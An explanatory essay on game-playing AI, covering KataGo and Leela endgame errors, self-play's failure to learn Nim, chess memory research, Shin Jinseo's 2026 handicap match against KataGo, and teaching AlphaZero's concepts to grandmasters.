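*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) compared Leela Chess Zero's moves with tablebases for three- and four-piece endgames. It tested an intermediate and a strong version, each with and without search. Haque's thesis of the same title added five-piece endgames. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025), a later study from the same group, summarizes the results. More training and deeper search both greatly increased the number of correct moves. But in some positions the network ranked the right move first and a short search switched to a wrong one. This is the opposite of what happens in the puzzles where search recovers a solution that Leela's last layers discard. Some difficult five-piece endgames were far too hard for even the strongest network with deep search.

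Leela can consult tablebases during a game, so it can avoid losing points to these errors. But they show that training left gaps in its play in positions with very few pieces. Leela's networks have changed a great deal since 2021, and the current ones may do better.

*Chess AI* (2021) reports a more extreme failure. In a composed puzzle with a forced checkmate, Leela examined 60 million positions without finding the mate. Of those positions, 92.5% followed a capture to which its policy network had given a probability of 15.8%, and 7.4% followed the check that solves the puzzle, to which the network had given a probability of 7.4%.

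Older programs also made more errors than their results suggested. The two best programs for Awari, a game of sowing seeds, seemed almost perfect until researchers solved the game in 2002. The programs had chosen a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases, according to Husna and Müller.

### KataGo and an exact solver for Go endgames

Late in a game of Go, safe stones can divide the board into regions that no longer affect one another. Husna and Müller used a solver that takes advantage of this:

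1. It finds the stones and territory that are already safe.
2. It splits the rest of the board into independent regions and analyses each one separately.
3. It works out each move's incentive, meaning how much the move improves the player's position in that region.
4. If one incentive is larger than all the others, that move is optimal. If the solver can't rank the top incentives, it searches through those moves to find the best final score.

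Because it never has to search the whole board at once, the solver can handle puzzles with solutions more than 60 moves long.

The researchers began with 22 problems from Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go*. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so any mistake by White loses the game. They also used modified versions in which safe stones separate the regions more clearly. To get more positions, they followed the solver's winning lines through nine of the problems and used versions of another with some regions removed.

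The table shows the share of positions in which KataGo chose a winning move. The weak network has 6 blocks of layers and the strong one has 18.

| Positions | Number | Weak network only | Strong network only | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 58.2% | 43.6% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 35.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 77.3% |
| Along the solver's winning lines | 126 | 78.4% | 94.3% | 84.0% | 98.3% |
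| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 95.8% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 99.7% |

On the original problems, the strong network was wrong 41.8% of the time without search and 26.4% with 100 visits. The two larger sets are easier, partly because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, while the original problems have only one or two.

Much more search did not remove the remaining errors. With the weak network, the success rate on the original and modified problems rose steadily but reached only about 60% at 102,400 visits. With the strong network, it rose at first and then fell. In one problem with a single winning move, nearly all the visits after the first 25,600 went to a losing move. In another, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits and later switched to a losing one. Its estimates for the winning and losing moves were about equally high, so its choice was partly luck.

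Husna and Müller found that KataGo's mistakes in simple endgames often involved long corridors. A corridor is a strip of one player's territory, one point wide, that the opponent can enter from one end. The theory behind these puzzles gives an exact value for blocking a corridor of n empty points, measured against the corridor's average worth:

gain = 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ points

In Go, blocking a corridor of two points gains half a point, and blocking one of three gains three quarters. For corridors of eight and nine points the gains are 0.992 and 0.996, a difference of 1/256 of a point. Final scores are whole numbers before komi, but the order of these moves can decide who gets the last point. KataGo's network has not learned the correct ranking, and it often ranks a simple capture above a move worth slightly more.

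This matters only in very close games. When a position along the solver's winning lines had one move with the largest incentive, the strong network picked that move 82.4% of the time and some winning move 92.6% of the time. With 100 visits, the figures were 85.0% and 97.6%. The researchers suggest that KataGo looks for any win and doesn't learn small differences between moves. That would fit its training, since a player ten points ahead gains little from playing the corridors in the right order.

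KataGo also played out the endgames against the solver with 500 visits per move. It kept its win in 90.8% of the games that started along the solver's winning lines, and in all the games that started from the simplified problems. That first result is poor for a superhuman player, but the positions are composed, with a margin of half a point, and many of them come from the same few problems. The networks also predate KataGo's switch to transformers.

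### Nim and its complete strategy

Nim has a much simpler solution than any Go endgame. Two players face several heaps of counters. A move removes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find the right move, write the heap sizes in binary and combine them by exclusive-or. Each digit of the result, called the nim-sum, is 1 if an odd number of heaps have a 1 in that place and 0 otherwise. The whole strategy is to leave a nim-sum of zero. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

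| Heap | Binary |
|---|---|
| 3 | 011 |
| 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 101 |
| Nim-sum | 010, which is 2 |

To cancel the 2, the player has to combine it with one of the heaps, which would turn 3 into 1, 4 into 6, or 5 into 7. Players can only remove counters, so the only winning move is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1.

The strategy works because every move changes exactly one heap, so any move from a nim-sum of zero makes it nonzero. A player facing a nonzero nim-sum can always return it to zero. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so a player who keeps restoring zero eventually takes the last counter.

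Nim is an impartial game: both players have the same moves available in any position. Every finite impartial game in which the last player to move wins is equivalent to a single Nim heap of some size, though finding that size can be very hard.

### Where self-play stops working

In *Impartial Games* (2022, since revised), Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. The five-heap game started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and the larger games added heaps of 11 and 13. The researchers checked the networks against the nim-sum throughout training.

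| Heaps | Possible positions | Visits per move | Value network names the right winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50%, the same as guessing |

With seven heaps, the policy network was also hardly better than choosing moves at random. The program found none of the three winning moves from the starting position, even with more than four million visits. Yet its rating against earlier versions of itself had risen for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off, so anyone who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that it was learning the game.

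Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best result from the standard starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in every position. A champion can steer the game towards positions it plays well. Suppose a game starts with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. A program can memorise the winning first move, taking both counters from the heap of 2. But to play well after some of the single counters are gone, it has to work out whether the number left is odd or even.

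*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) found the same gap in an AlphaZero program playing a game small enough to check every legal position. The program played optimally, but its value network was wrong about many positions, sometimes predicting a loss with high confidence when the player could force a win. The errors were concentrated in positions the program had rarely or never visited in training.

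Even the five-heap program misjudged some positions badly. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9. The policy network gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight, and the search tried the winning move only about nine times in more than four million visits. The value network correctly rated taking eight as a losing move, but it probably misjudged the winning move, because otherwise the search should have switched to it. The five-heap game has only 3,840 positions, and a program that worked through them all would solve it at once, so this failure partly reflects how this kind of search depends on its network.

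### Why odd and even are hard to learn

Zhou and Riis blame parity, the question of whether a number is odd or even. The last binary digit of the nim-sum is 1 if an odd number of heaps have an odd number of counters and 0 otherwise, so adding or removing one counter anywhere flips it. Someone who sees only part of a large Nim board can tell practically nothing about who is winning, whereas someone who sees all but one corner of a Go board can usually still make a good guess.

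Neural networks learn by small improvements, so it helps if a partly correct rule does better than guessing. A chess network can first learn that the side with more pieces usually wins, and refine this later. Parity has no useful partial rule like this, because a rule that ignores even one heap does no better than guessing.

Self-play makes this harder because weak players often lose winning positions, which then enter the training data wrongly labelled as losses. In earlier work, Zhou and Riis found that even a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network to guessing at parity. The search then has no useful guidance, so the next network learns from a search little better than chance.

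Two control experiments support this explanation. When the researchers replaced the five-heap program's network with a table that stored each position separately, the program's policy accuracy roughly doubled, to about 80%. They also tried a version in which each player owns certain heaps and can take counters only from those. The best strategy there is to take one counter at a time, and the original kind of network learned it within ten rounds of training.

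Neither experiment isolates parity completely. The table's value estimates were no better than the network's, and the researchers did not try a table with seven heaps, where training had failed altogether. The game with separate heaps is also much easier overall, because the same kind of move is right in every position. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they did not try networks that ignore the order of the heaps, or newer variants of AlphaZero's search.

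### Changing what the network sees

Riis (2024) found in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* that a network can learn much of Nim if it also sees the previous position. If a player has just left a nim-sum of zero, the new nim-sum depends only on the opponent's move, so the player can calculate it without the unchanged heaps.

In the earlier example, the winning move left heaps of 1, 4 and 5. Suppose the opponent reduces the 5 to 2. Combining 5 and 2 by exclusive-or gives 7, which is also the nim-sum of the new board. The player now needs a heap that becomes smaller when combined with 7. Combining 4 with 7 gives 3, so the player reduces the 4 to 3, which leaves 1, 3 and 2, with a nim-sum of zero.

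Riis trained networks on a million such replies, with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. A network given only the current position chose a correct reply about 8% of the time, while one also given the previous position reached 99.998%. The second network's accuracy first stalled at about 54%, when nearly all its wrong moves had every binary digit right except the last, which it later learned.

This is a large improvement, but on an easier task. The network trained on correct answers rather than on the results of its own games. The previous position always had a nim-sum of zero, so the method can't find the first winning move from an arbitrary starting position. Riis reports a single training run for each network and leaves self-play to a separate study.

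He also trained four simple policies whose games reveal the nim-sum. For example, if both sides always remove one counter, the winner depends only on whether the total number of counters is odd, which gives the last binary digit of the nim-sum. By playing out these policies in turn, the program correctly classified all 2,000 test positions as winning or losing. Using only the first policy, it got 76.8% right. Here too, the researcher supplied the policies and the network learned to imitate them.

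Riis proves that a restricted type of network, with a fixed number of layers and bounded weights, can't play Nim perfectly on boards of every size from the current position alone. The proof doesn't explain the failure at seven heaps, because ordinary networks fall outside its assumptions. Zhou and Riis used a recurrent network, which could in principle keep a running nim-sum as it reads the heaps, but theirs didn't learn to do this.

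*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, July 2026) tested both earlier positions and correct answers within self-play, using Connect Four and Chomp. Chomp is an impartial game played on a grid of squares. A move removes a square and everything below and to the right of it, and the player who has to take the poisoned top-left square loses. The table shows how often the programs' moves matched an exact solver's in 60 complete games per entry.

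| Game | Self-play only | Recent positions added to the input | Solver's moves added to the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 60.9% | 48.3% | 94.8% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 47.4% | 46.3% | 100% |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | not tested | 84.9% |

Showing the network recent positions did not help in Chomp. This does not contradict Riis, because the change between two Chomp positions has no known rule like the one in Nim, and these programs had to learn from self-play. On square Chomp boards, the basic program matched the solver on every winning turn in the games the researchers examined. Square boards have an easy strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other line.

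Adding the solver's moves to the training helped a lot in Chomp, so the networks could represent much more of the strategy than self-play had taught them. Kong and colleagues conclude that the training signal was plausibly what limited the networks. But the program that played 60 flawless games on the 10-by-11 board matched the solver in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions, so it was still closer to a champion than an expert.

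The Connect Four figures are harder to interpret because the solver gives quicker wins a higher score, so some of the mismatches may be moves that win more slowly. This can't explain all of them, since the basic program's play also swung between won, drawn and lost positions.

### What Nim says about Go

A training method that produces masterful Go programs failed to find the strategy for Nim, even though that strategy can be stated in one sentence. A program that succeeds at a complicated game may therefore still miss a simple rule in another. The exact limit of seven heaps is less significant, because it comes from a small network and one set of training choices. Most people who play Nim perfectly were also probably taught the rule rather than finding it themselves.

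Zhou and Riis call the limitation "profound and fundamental". Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows* more modestly describes the work as helping to map where current methods can struggle. This description fits the evidence better, because Zhou and Riis chose Nim expecting parity to cause trouble, and few positions in Go or chess depend so completely on parity.

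To look for the same weakness in chess, Zhou and Riis built a position that works like a small game of Nim. Leela's policy network gave a 50.4% probability to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. But its value network put White's chances after the winning move at 90.3%, and the search found the move within a few visits. Zhou and Riis also describe a position from a real game in which Leela missed a forced mate in five after more than a million visits, but that position does not obviously involve parity.

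Go comes closest to Nim in endgames like Husna and Müller's, where a player has to combine the values of separate regions exactly. KataGo makes errors there that more search does not reliably fix, but even without search its strong network solves more than half of the original problems, far more than guessing would. Approximate values for the regions are usually enough to find a good move in Go, while in Nim an estimate that is off by one counter is useless.

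## How the programs' play compares with human play

Strong chess and Go players also rely on approximate judgements that they often can't fully explain. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how strong players choose moves, mostly in chess. They found that experts recognise an enormous number of patterns, which help them decide what to calculate. A policy network guides a tree search in much the same way. But people and programs differ greatly in how they acquire patterns and how many positions they examine.

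### What experts remember

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot began this research by asking chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. He found that world-class players arrived at good moves much sooner than weaker experts, though they did not consider many more moves. In his view, the former world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. De Groot also showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory, which the best players could do almost perfectly.

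In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) studied what players remember of a position by giving two tasks to three people, ranging from a novice to a master. In one, the players copied a position that stayed in view. In the other, they rebuilt a position after seeing it for five seconds. Pieces that a player put down in quick succession, or after a single glance at the board, probably formed one unit in memory, which the researchers called a chunk. A long pause suggested that the player was moving on to the next chunk. The master's chunks were larger than the weaker players' but contained no more than five or six pieces.

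In recall tests with real positions, good amateurs put about half the pieces back correctly and novices about a third. When researchers put the same pieces on random squares, everyone from master to novice recalled only three or four. Masters therefore rely on remembering arrangements they have seen many times, not simply on a better memory for chessboards.

Later experiments showed that experts keep a small advantage even with random material. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, collected 55 experiments from chess, music, programming and other fields, and experts did better in 49 of them. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for studies that may have gone unpublished. Chunks can explain this result, because a few familiar groups of pieces turn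 up by chance on a random board and experts know more of them. A theory in which experts take in the board only as a whole can't explain it, because a random board has no meaningful whole.

Estimates of how many chunks a chess master knows range from 10,000 to 300,000, but they are indirect because they come from computer simulations of the recall task. In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Chassy and Gobet (2011) measured knowledge of opening moves instead, and did so more directly. In 76,562 games from 2008, they recorded when a player first left the known opening lines, assuming that this player knew the line up to that point. They estimate that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves, though the figure also depends on how many alternatives they assumed at each turn.

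In the original chunking theory, short-term memory holds only about seven chunks, so a player whose chunks had six pieces each could recall about 42 pieces. In *Templates in Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) showed players up to five positions for five seconds each, which can add up to more than 100 pieces. The share that players recalled fell as the number of boards grew, but the experts still remembered more pieces than the theory allowed. Gobet and Simon proposed that chunks a player uses often develop into templates, which have a fixed core and slots for details that vary. For instance, a template might hold the usual pawn structure of an opening and leave open which square a bishop stands on.

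Patterns in Go seem to be less clearly separated than those in chess. *Perception in Chess* had used pauses to separate chunks, and *Skilled perception in Go* (1976), by the psychologist Reitman, tried this with a Go master and a beginner. No single pause length divided either player's recall into consistent groups. The patterns overlapped, so one stone could belong to several. This makes sense in Go, where a stone often supports one group while threatening another, but a study of one master is weak evidence.

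Human patterns can also be narrow. Chess players find a position harder to recall when it is a mirror image of a normal one, which suggests that their chunks are tied to particular squares. Chassy and Gobet describe an experiment in which players who specialised in certain openings were much better at recalling positions and finding good moves in those openings than in others. The difference was about 200 Elo points, so a grandmaster in an unfamiliar opening would play like a master. This loss of strength is much milder than KataGo's when an opponent leads it into building a ring.

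### How far experts calculate

Chassy and Gobet review studies that included weaker players and consistently found that stronger players search more. De Groot's earlier experiments had suggested that the best players hardly search more than others, but he had mostly compared grandmasters with players who were already strong. In one of the later studies, Campitelli and Gobet used very complicated positions and found that better players searched deeper and considered more positions, sometimes ten times as many as in earlier experiments. The researchers concluded that experts rely mostly on pattern recognition in simple positions or when short of time, but calculate extensively in complicated positions when they have enough time.

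Van Opheusden and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023 with a simpler game, in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of 4 by 9 squares. They fitted a computer model of search to people's moves, and the model had to search deeper to match more experienced players. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses a closely related model to represent expert play. It runs 636 steps of search per move, or about five moves ahead, which is the average for experienced players of the four-in-a-row game. That figure comes from the model that best imitates those players, because the positions a person considers can't be counted directly.

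Human experts therefore combine patterns with calculation, as the programs do. Chase and Simon thought that chunks help players choose moves because many chunks come with an idea of what to play. A policy network's probabilities serve the same purpose. Chassy and Gobet describe opening knowledge as "compiled search", because it puts decades of analysis by many people into a form that a player can use immediately. The term also suits a policy network trained by self-play.

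### Four differences

Programs need far more games than people do to learn to play well. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in its first three-day run, while a person who played ten games a day for twenty years would play 73,000. These figures overstate the gap somewhat, because people also learn from teachers, books and other people's games, whereas AlphaGo Zero discovered everything from the rules. But a novice can learn how to avoid the ring attack from one explanation, while KataGo's developers needed a large number of training games to teach it the same thing.

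Programs also examine far more positions than people do. KataGo can consider 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. In Shin Jinseo's 2026 match against KataGo, Shin had five hours per game, which in a game of 290 moves is about two minutes for each of his moves. To consider 26,000 variations in that time, he would have had to get through more than 200 a second. People can compete at all only because they are extremely selective about which moves they consider. The programs are also selective compared with older ones, but they have time to examine many more moves that turn out to be useless.

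People traditionally learned joseki, the standard corner sequences of the opening, as moves to play through to the end. Nate Morse told Lantz that KataGo plays them much more flexibly. It will stop partway through a sequence to play elsewhere, or mix moves from several sequences, because a stone in another corner has changed which result is good. Morse thinks a library of joseki would make KataGo weaker. Only a few sequences are so forcing that both players should usually follow them.

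This difference is one of degree. Human players can also adjust a pattern by using a template with slots, and strong players choose a joseki partly by what stands in the neighbouring corners. The programs don't adjust correctly to everything on the board either. Lan and colleagues showed that a meaningless stone can make KataGo misplay a fight elsewhere, at least when it searches little. KataGo's patterns seem to take in more of the board than a person's usually do, which works very well in the openings that arise in self-play.

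People and programs have also pursued different goals. Neither AlphaGo nor AlphaGo Zero took the margin of victory into account, so AlphaGo would choose a move that wins by 1 point in 99% of games over one that wins by 20 points in 95%. When it was ahead, it often gave up points in ways that looked careless to human observers. People can't calculate a winning percentage during a game, so they count territory. Morse adds an estimate of what his strong and weak groups will be worth later, and judges whether the total is enough to win.

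KataGo chooses moves using estimates of both the score and its chance of winning, so it gives away fewer points when it is ahead. The score estimates also make it more useful to human players, who can relate a loss of two points to what they see on the board more easily than a drop of four percentage points in the chance of winning.

### Moves 37 and 78

In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a good move that fell outside the patterns familiar to human players. Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Players normally considered the fifth line too high for a shoulder hit because it lets the opponent take solid territory underneath. Professional commentators at first thought the move might be a mistake, but the stone later proved useful in the centre, and AlphaGo won the game.

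AlphaGo's policy network was first trained on human games. According to DeepMind, it estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a person would play this move. The search examined the move anyway and eventually selected it. The program had learned to predict human moves and then improved on them. This is good evidence that it didn't merely copy human patterns, though it doesn't show what reasoning, if any, a person could extract from the move.

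In the fourth game, Lee was behind when he played his 78th move, wedging a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the centre. DeepMind later said that AlphaGo had assigned this move about as low a probability as its own move 37. AlphaGo replied badly, but its estimate of its winning chances did not drop until about eight moves later. Lee won the game, his only win of the match.

AlphaGo's search gives few visits to moves with a very low prior, so it may have looked at the wedge too briefly to find the right reply. Later analysis suggests that a correct answer would have kept AlphaGo ahead, so Lee's move was a brilliant practical choice rather than a refutation of AlphaGo's earlier play. Lee exposed this weakness in a real game, without an adversarial program to help him find it.

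### How often programs and people choose the same move

A simple way to compare play is to show a program positions from human games and count how often it picks the move the person played. Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues did this in 2020 when they introduced Maia, a set of chess networks trained on human games from Lichess rather than self-play. Each network learned from players at a single rating level, with levels ranging from 1100 to 1900, and plays without search.

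At its best, Maia predicted slightly more than half of human players' moves. Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, tested at several strengths, predicted at most about 46%. Weakening an ordinary engine did not make it play like a weak person, because it made different mistakes. The later Maia-2 uses a single network for all skill levels and matches human moves slightly more often than Maia.

In Go, the original AlphaGo policy network predicted 57% of the moves in games between strong human players. Silver and colleagues later trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it after a day of training. KataGo's developer, David Wu, has since released a separate network that takes a player's rank as input and predicts what someone of that rank would play. KataGo's main network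 doesn't do this, because its training rewards strong moves whether or not a person would choose them.

These percentages are weaker evidence of shared reasoning than they may seem. In many positions only one move makes sense, such as taking back a piece, and any competent player will find it. This raises the agreement between programs and people even if they think quite differently. But two people with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, so no program could match all human moves. The gap between Maia and the ordinary engines is more informative than either figure alone, because it shows that human choices have regularities, including regular mistakes, that a program can learn from human games but doesn't pick up from self-play.

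### Shin Jinseo's match against KataGo

In July 2026, ten years after the match between Lee and AlphaGo, Shin played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He received two stones, which put him about 18.5 points ahead at the start. 박 reported in *인류 최강 신진서, '2점 접바둑'으로 '최강 AI' 이길까* that other professionals had lost to KataGo even when given three or four stones, and that Shin had never beaten a program with two stones before the invitation. According to The Korea Times, many experts would have counted a single win as a success.

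The match conditions limited KataGo's computation. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), it had 20 seconds for each move and had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, which are powerful consumer hardware, but it can run on far more powerful hardware.

| Game | Winner | Moves | Margin | Shin's loss from his 18.5-point start |
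|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | KataGo, by resignation | 245 | about 28.8 points (estimate when Shin resigned) | about 47 points |
| 2 | Shin | 290 | 4.5 points | about 14 points |
| 3 | Shin | 221 | 11.5 points | about 7 points |

#### Game one

KataGo began by approaching one of Shin's corner stones from three spaces away, which people rarely do. Shin thought the move may have cost KataGo about a point, but Son reported in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that he said it made his month of preparation useless. According to Morse, Shin took the odd move as a sign that KataGo was trying to exploit him, played too cautiously, and then felt forced to attack. At move 103 he started a fight to split KataGo's groups, and the estimated winning chances turned against him for the first time. KataGo then captured five of his stones in the lower right.

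#### Game two

This time a memorised sequence helped Shin. Early in the game, the players entered the flying knife, one of the longest and most complicated joseki, and followed it for 53 moves, which settled about a quarter of the board. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that KataGo started the sequence, while International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* says Shin steered the game into it. Both may be right, because KataGo invaded the corner and Shin then chose the complicated continuation.

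Morse thinks KataGo headed for these complications because they would be very hard for an opponent to work out during the game. But Shin had learned the correct moves in advance, partly from KataGo itself. Nothing in KataGo's training or input indicated that an opponent might have done so. With a quarter of the board settled, KataGo had less room to catch up.

Shin had planned to avoid fighting, but when a battle began in the centre, he saw that he had time on his clock and cut KataGo's large group in two. The broadcast's estimate of his winning chances fell to 89% at one point, and Shin said afterwards that he had briefly thought he was losing. He found the right moves and won by 4.5 points.

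#### Game three

Shin won the last game by playing quietly. He spent almost two and a half minutes on his first move and chose one outside the lines he had studied. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 '신'의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 '자유의지' AI의 완벽함 깨* quotes him as saying that KataGo probably knew the path he took but he did not. He liked his position after the opening and avoided large fights.

Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* reports that Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the game, noticed Shin knowingly accept a small loss in the upper right to avoid complications. Morse observed the same thing about the game as a whole. Shin was giving up points to make his win safer, as AlphaGo used to do when it was ahead. Evidently a person with a large lead can also play to improve the chance of winning, even without being able to calculate it.

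### Reading against judgement

Go players distinguish between reading, or working out a sequence of moves, and judgement, or deciding how good the resulting position is. Morse thinks KataGo's advantage lies in judgement, although most people assume that a computer's advantage lies in reading. In his opinion, Shin read better than KataGo in all three games, but his reading often led to two very different positions, each of which left him ahead by seven to nine points, and he couldn't tell which was better. KataGo makes such comparisons far more accurately.

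Some of the evidence in earlier sections supports him. AlphaGo Zero's network without search was almost as strong as the program that beat the European champion, so good judgement of moves and positions accounts for much of its strength. KataGo's known failures also tend to occur where exact calculation matters, as in Husna and Müller's endgame problems or when a ring is short of liberties. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a blog post about training KataGo on a very difficult Go problem, lists large fights and unusual shapes among the weaknesses of modern Go programs.

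Shin's own assessment, however, suggests that KataGo's advantage lay more in reading than in judging quiet positions. Before the match he put his winning chances below 10% if the game turned into a middle-game fight and at 60 to 70% or more if he reached a close endgame. Fights depend heavily on reading, so he evidently did not expect to out-read KataGo. The first game went as he feared, although he won the fight in the second. The third game had little fighting, and KataGo gained only about 7 points in 221 moves. If its advantage were mainly in judging quiet positions, one might expect it to have gained more.

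Morse also tells a story that fits badly with his own view, because it suggests that KataGo was not a mediocre reader in at least one game. While studying a game that KataGo had played against itself, he thought it had overlooked a clever tactical move about 50 moves ahead. The program's records showed that it had foreseen the move and allowed it anyway, as the most complicated way to try to avoid losing by a point.

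The ratings with and without search are also hard to interpret. Five seconds of search per move added more than 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's network, but this doesn't by itself prove that looking ahead matters more than judging positions well. The search uses the value network to evaluate the position at the end of each line of play, so it would add much less with a less accurate value network.

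Reading and judgement are also hard to separate, because training copies the results of the search into the network. A finished program's apparent judgement comes partly from reading it did in millions of earlier games. Similarly, a professional who recognises at a glance that a group is dead is drawing on hundreds of similar cases they worked out as a student.

Morse is probably right that KataGo's judgement is much better than any human's, and that people underrate how much this contributes to its strength. His stronger claim, that Shin is the better reader, is based on one expert's impression of three games. In those games KataGo had 20 seconds a move, while Shin could take several minutes over difficult moves.

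### What a handicap match can't show

Shin's starting lead shrank in every game, by 7 points in the best one, so his victory doesn't mean that he could beat KataGo on even terms. Morse doesn't believe that Shin could almost hold his own by taking Black without giving komi, even though 7 points is close to fair komi. A player with a large lead can avoid risks and give up a few points for safety, but in an even game Shin would have to outplay KataGo somewhere. Shin himself said that protecting a position would hardly be enough to win such a game, and that he would have to go back to his usual fighting style.

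Three games are also too few to measure Shin's chances even with two stones. Someone with a 30% chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three about 22% of the time, and someone with a 10% chance would do so about 3% of the time. By Morse's estimate, the Chinese program FineArt wins about nine in ten online games against professionals while giving them two stones. Shin's result makes it unlikely that he is as badly outmatched as they are, but it doesn't show whether he is the favourite. Shin himself said that he still couldn't claim to beat KataGo consistently at this handicap.

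The comparison with FineArt's opponents also has problems, because those games are casual and allow a minute per move. Shin had five hours, a large prize to play for and months to study KataGo. He could practise against KataGo because anyone can download it, but KataGo had no information about him, whereas two human champions can both prepare for each other.

KataGo's ordinary training also doesn't prepare it well for handicap games. When a program starts with a winning chance of about 1%, most sensible moves score almost equally badly, so the scores give it little basis for choosing those that would trouble a human opponent. Shin noticed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. To deal with this, its developers built a handicap mode, training KataGo in games between a copy with more search and a copy with less so that it learned to try moves a weaker player would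 answer badly. The organisers turned some of these features down for the match and may restore them for the next one. A stronger setting could change the result at two stones without any change to the network.

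## What people have learned from the programs

Shin Jinseo prepared for his match by studying KataGo, and a sequence he had memorised helped him win the second game. But a player can memorise a sequence without understanding it, and it stops helping once the opponent plays a different move. If people can apply an idea from a program to positions they have never seen, they can grasp the idea, and it covers more than a single move. Kellin Pelrine did this with the ring attack on KataGo. A failed attempt to teach an idea would be weaker evidence, since a sound idea may still be hard to explain.

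### Searching AlphaZero for new concepts

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomasev and colleagues tried to find chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and to teach them to grandmasters. They published the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task, with the irrelevant parts removed. They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations of one layer of the network.

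A linear probe also finds a direction, but it needs positions that someone has already labelled with the concept. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search instead of labels:

1. They start from a position and take the line of play that the search prefers, along with a worse line that it considered. They skip pairs that the search rates about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.
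2. They run the positions from both lines through the network and record the activations at one layer. Call these z⁺ₜ for the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for the worse one, where t counts the moves.
3. They look for a list of weights v that gives the preferred line the higher score at every step:

   v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

Among the lists of weights that meet these conditions, the researchers choose the one with the smallest total size, which sets most of the weights to zero. They then add more conditions of the same kind, using worse lines that branch off later, because v is less likely to meet a larger number of conditions by accident.

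Some good plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. For these plans, the researchers reverse the inequality so that the preferred line has less of the concept.

To decide which layers to search, the researchers used 17,184 positions to count how many independent directions the activations covered for AlphaZero's games and for grandmasters' games. In two of the last layers, AlphaZero's games covered more directions than the human games, although the board positions themselves covered fewer. The researchers take this as a sign that these layers hold concepts missing from human play. The sign is only a rough one, because an extra direction in the activations may not be an idea anyone could use.

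Most directions found this way could still be useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. They used the direction v to find other positions that meet the same conditions, which they call prototypes, and trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of them. If the concept was useful, that version also got better at prototypes it had not trained on. Prototypes chosen with a random direction should not produce this improvement.

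The second filter tests whether a concept is new. The researchers tried to rebuild v from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept the concept if AlphaZero's directions gave a closer match. This compares the concept with what people have played, which is narrower than what they know, since a grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely get a chance to use it.

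### Teaching four grandmasters

The prototypes that survived became puzzles. In one, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back rank so it can regroup on the other side of the board. This plan gives Black time to respond, but the researchers say it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

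Four leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions, first solved puzzles without help. They then studied examples with AlphaZero's moves and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

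The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per test for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. If those counts are right, the group's total rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player improved by one puzzle. The player who scored zero on the first test could not have scored lower on the second.

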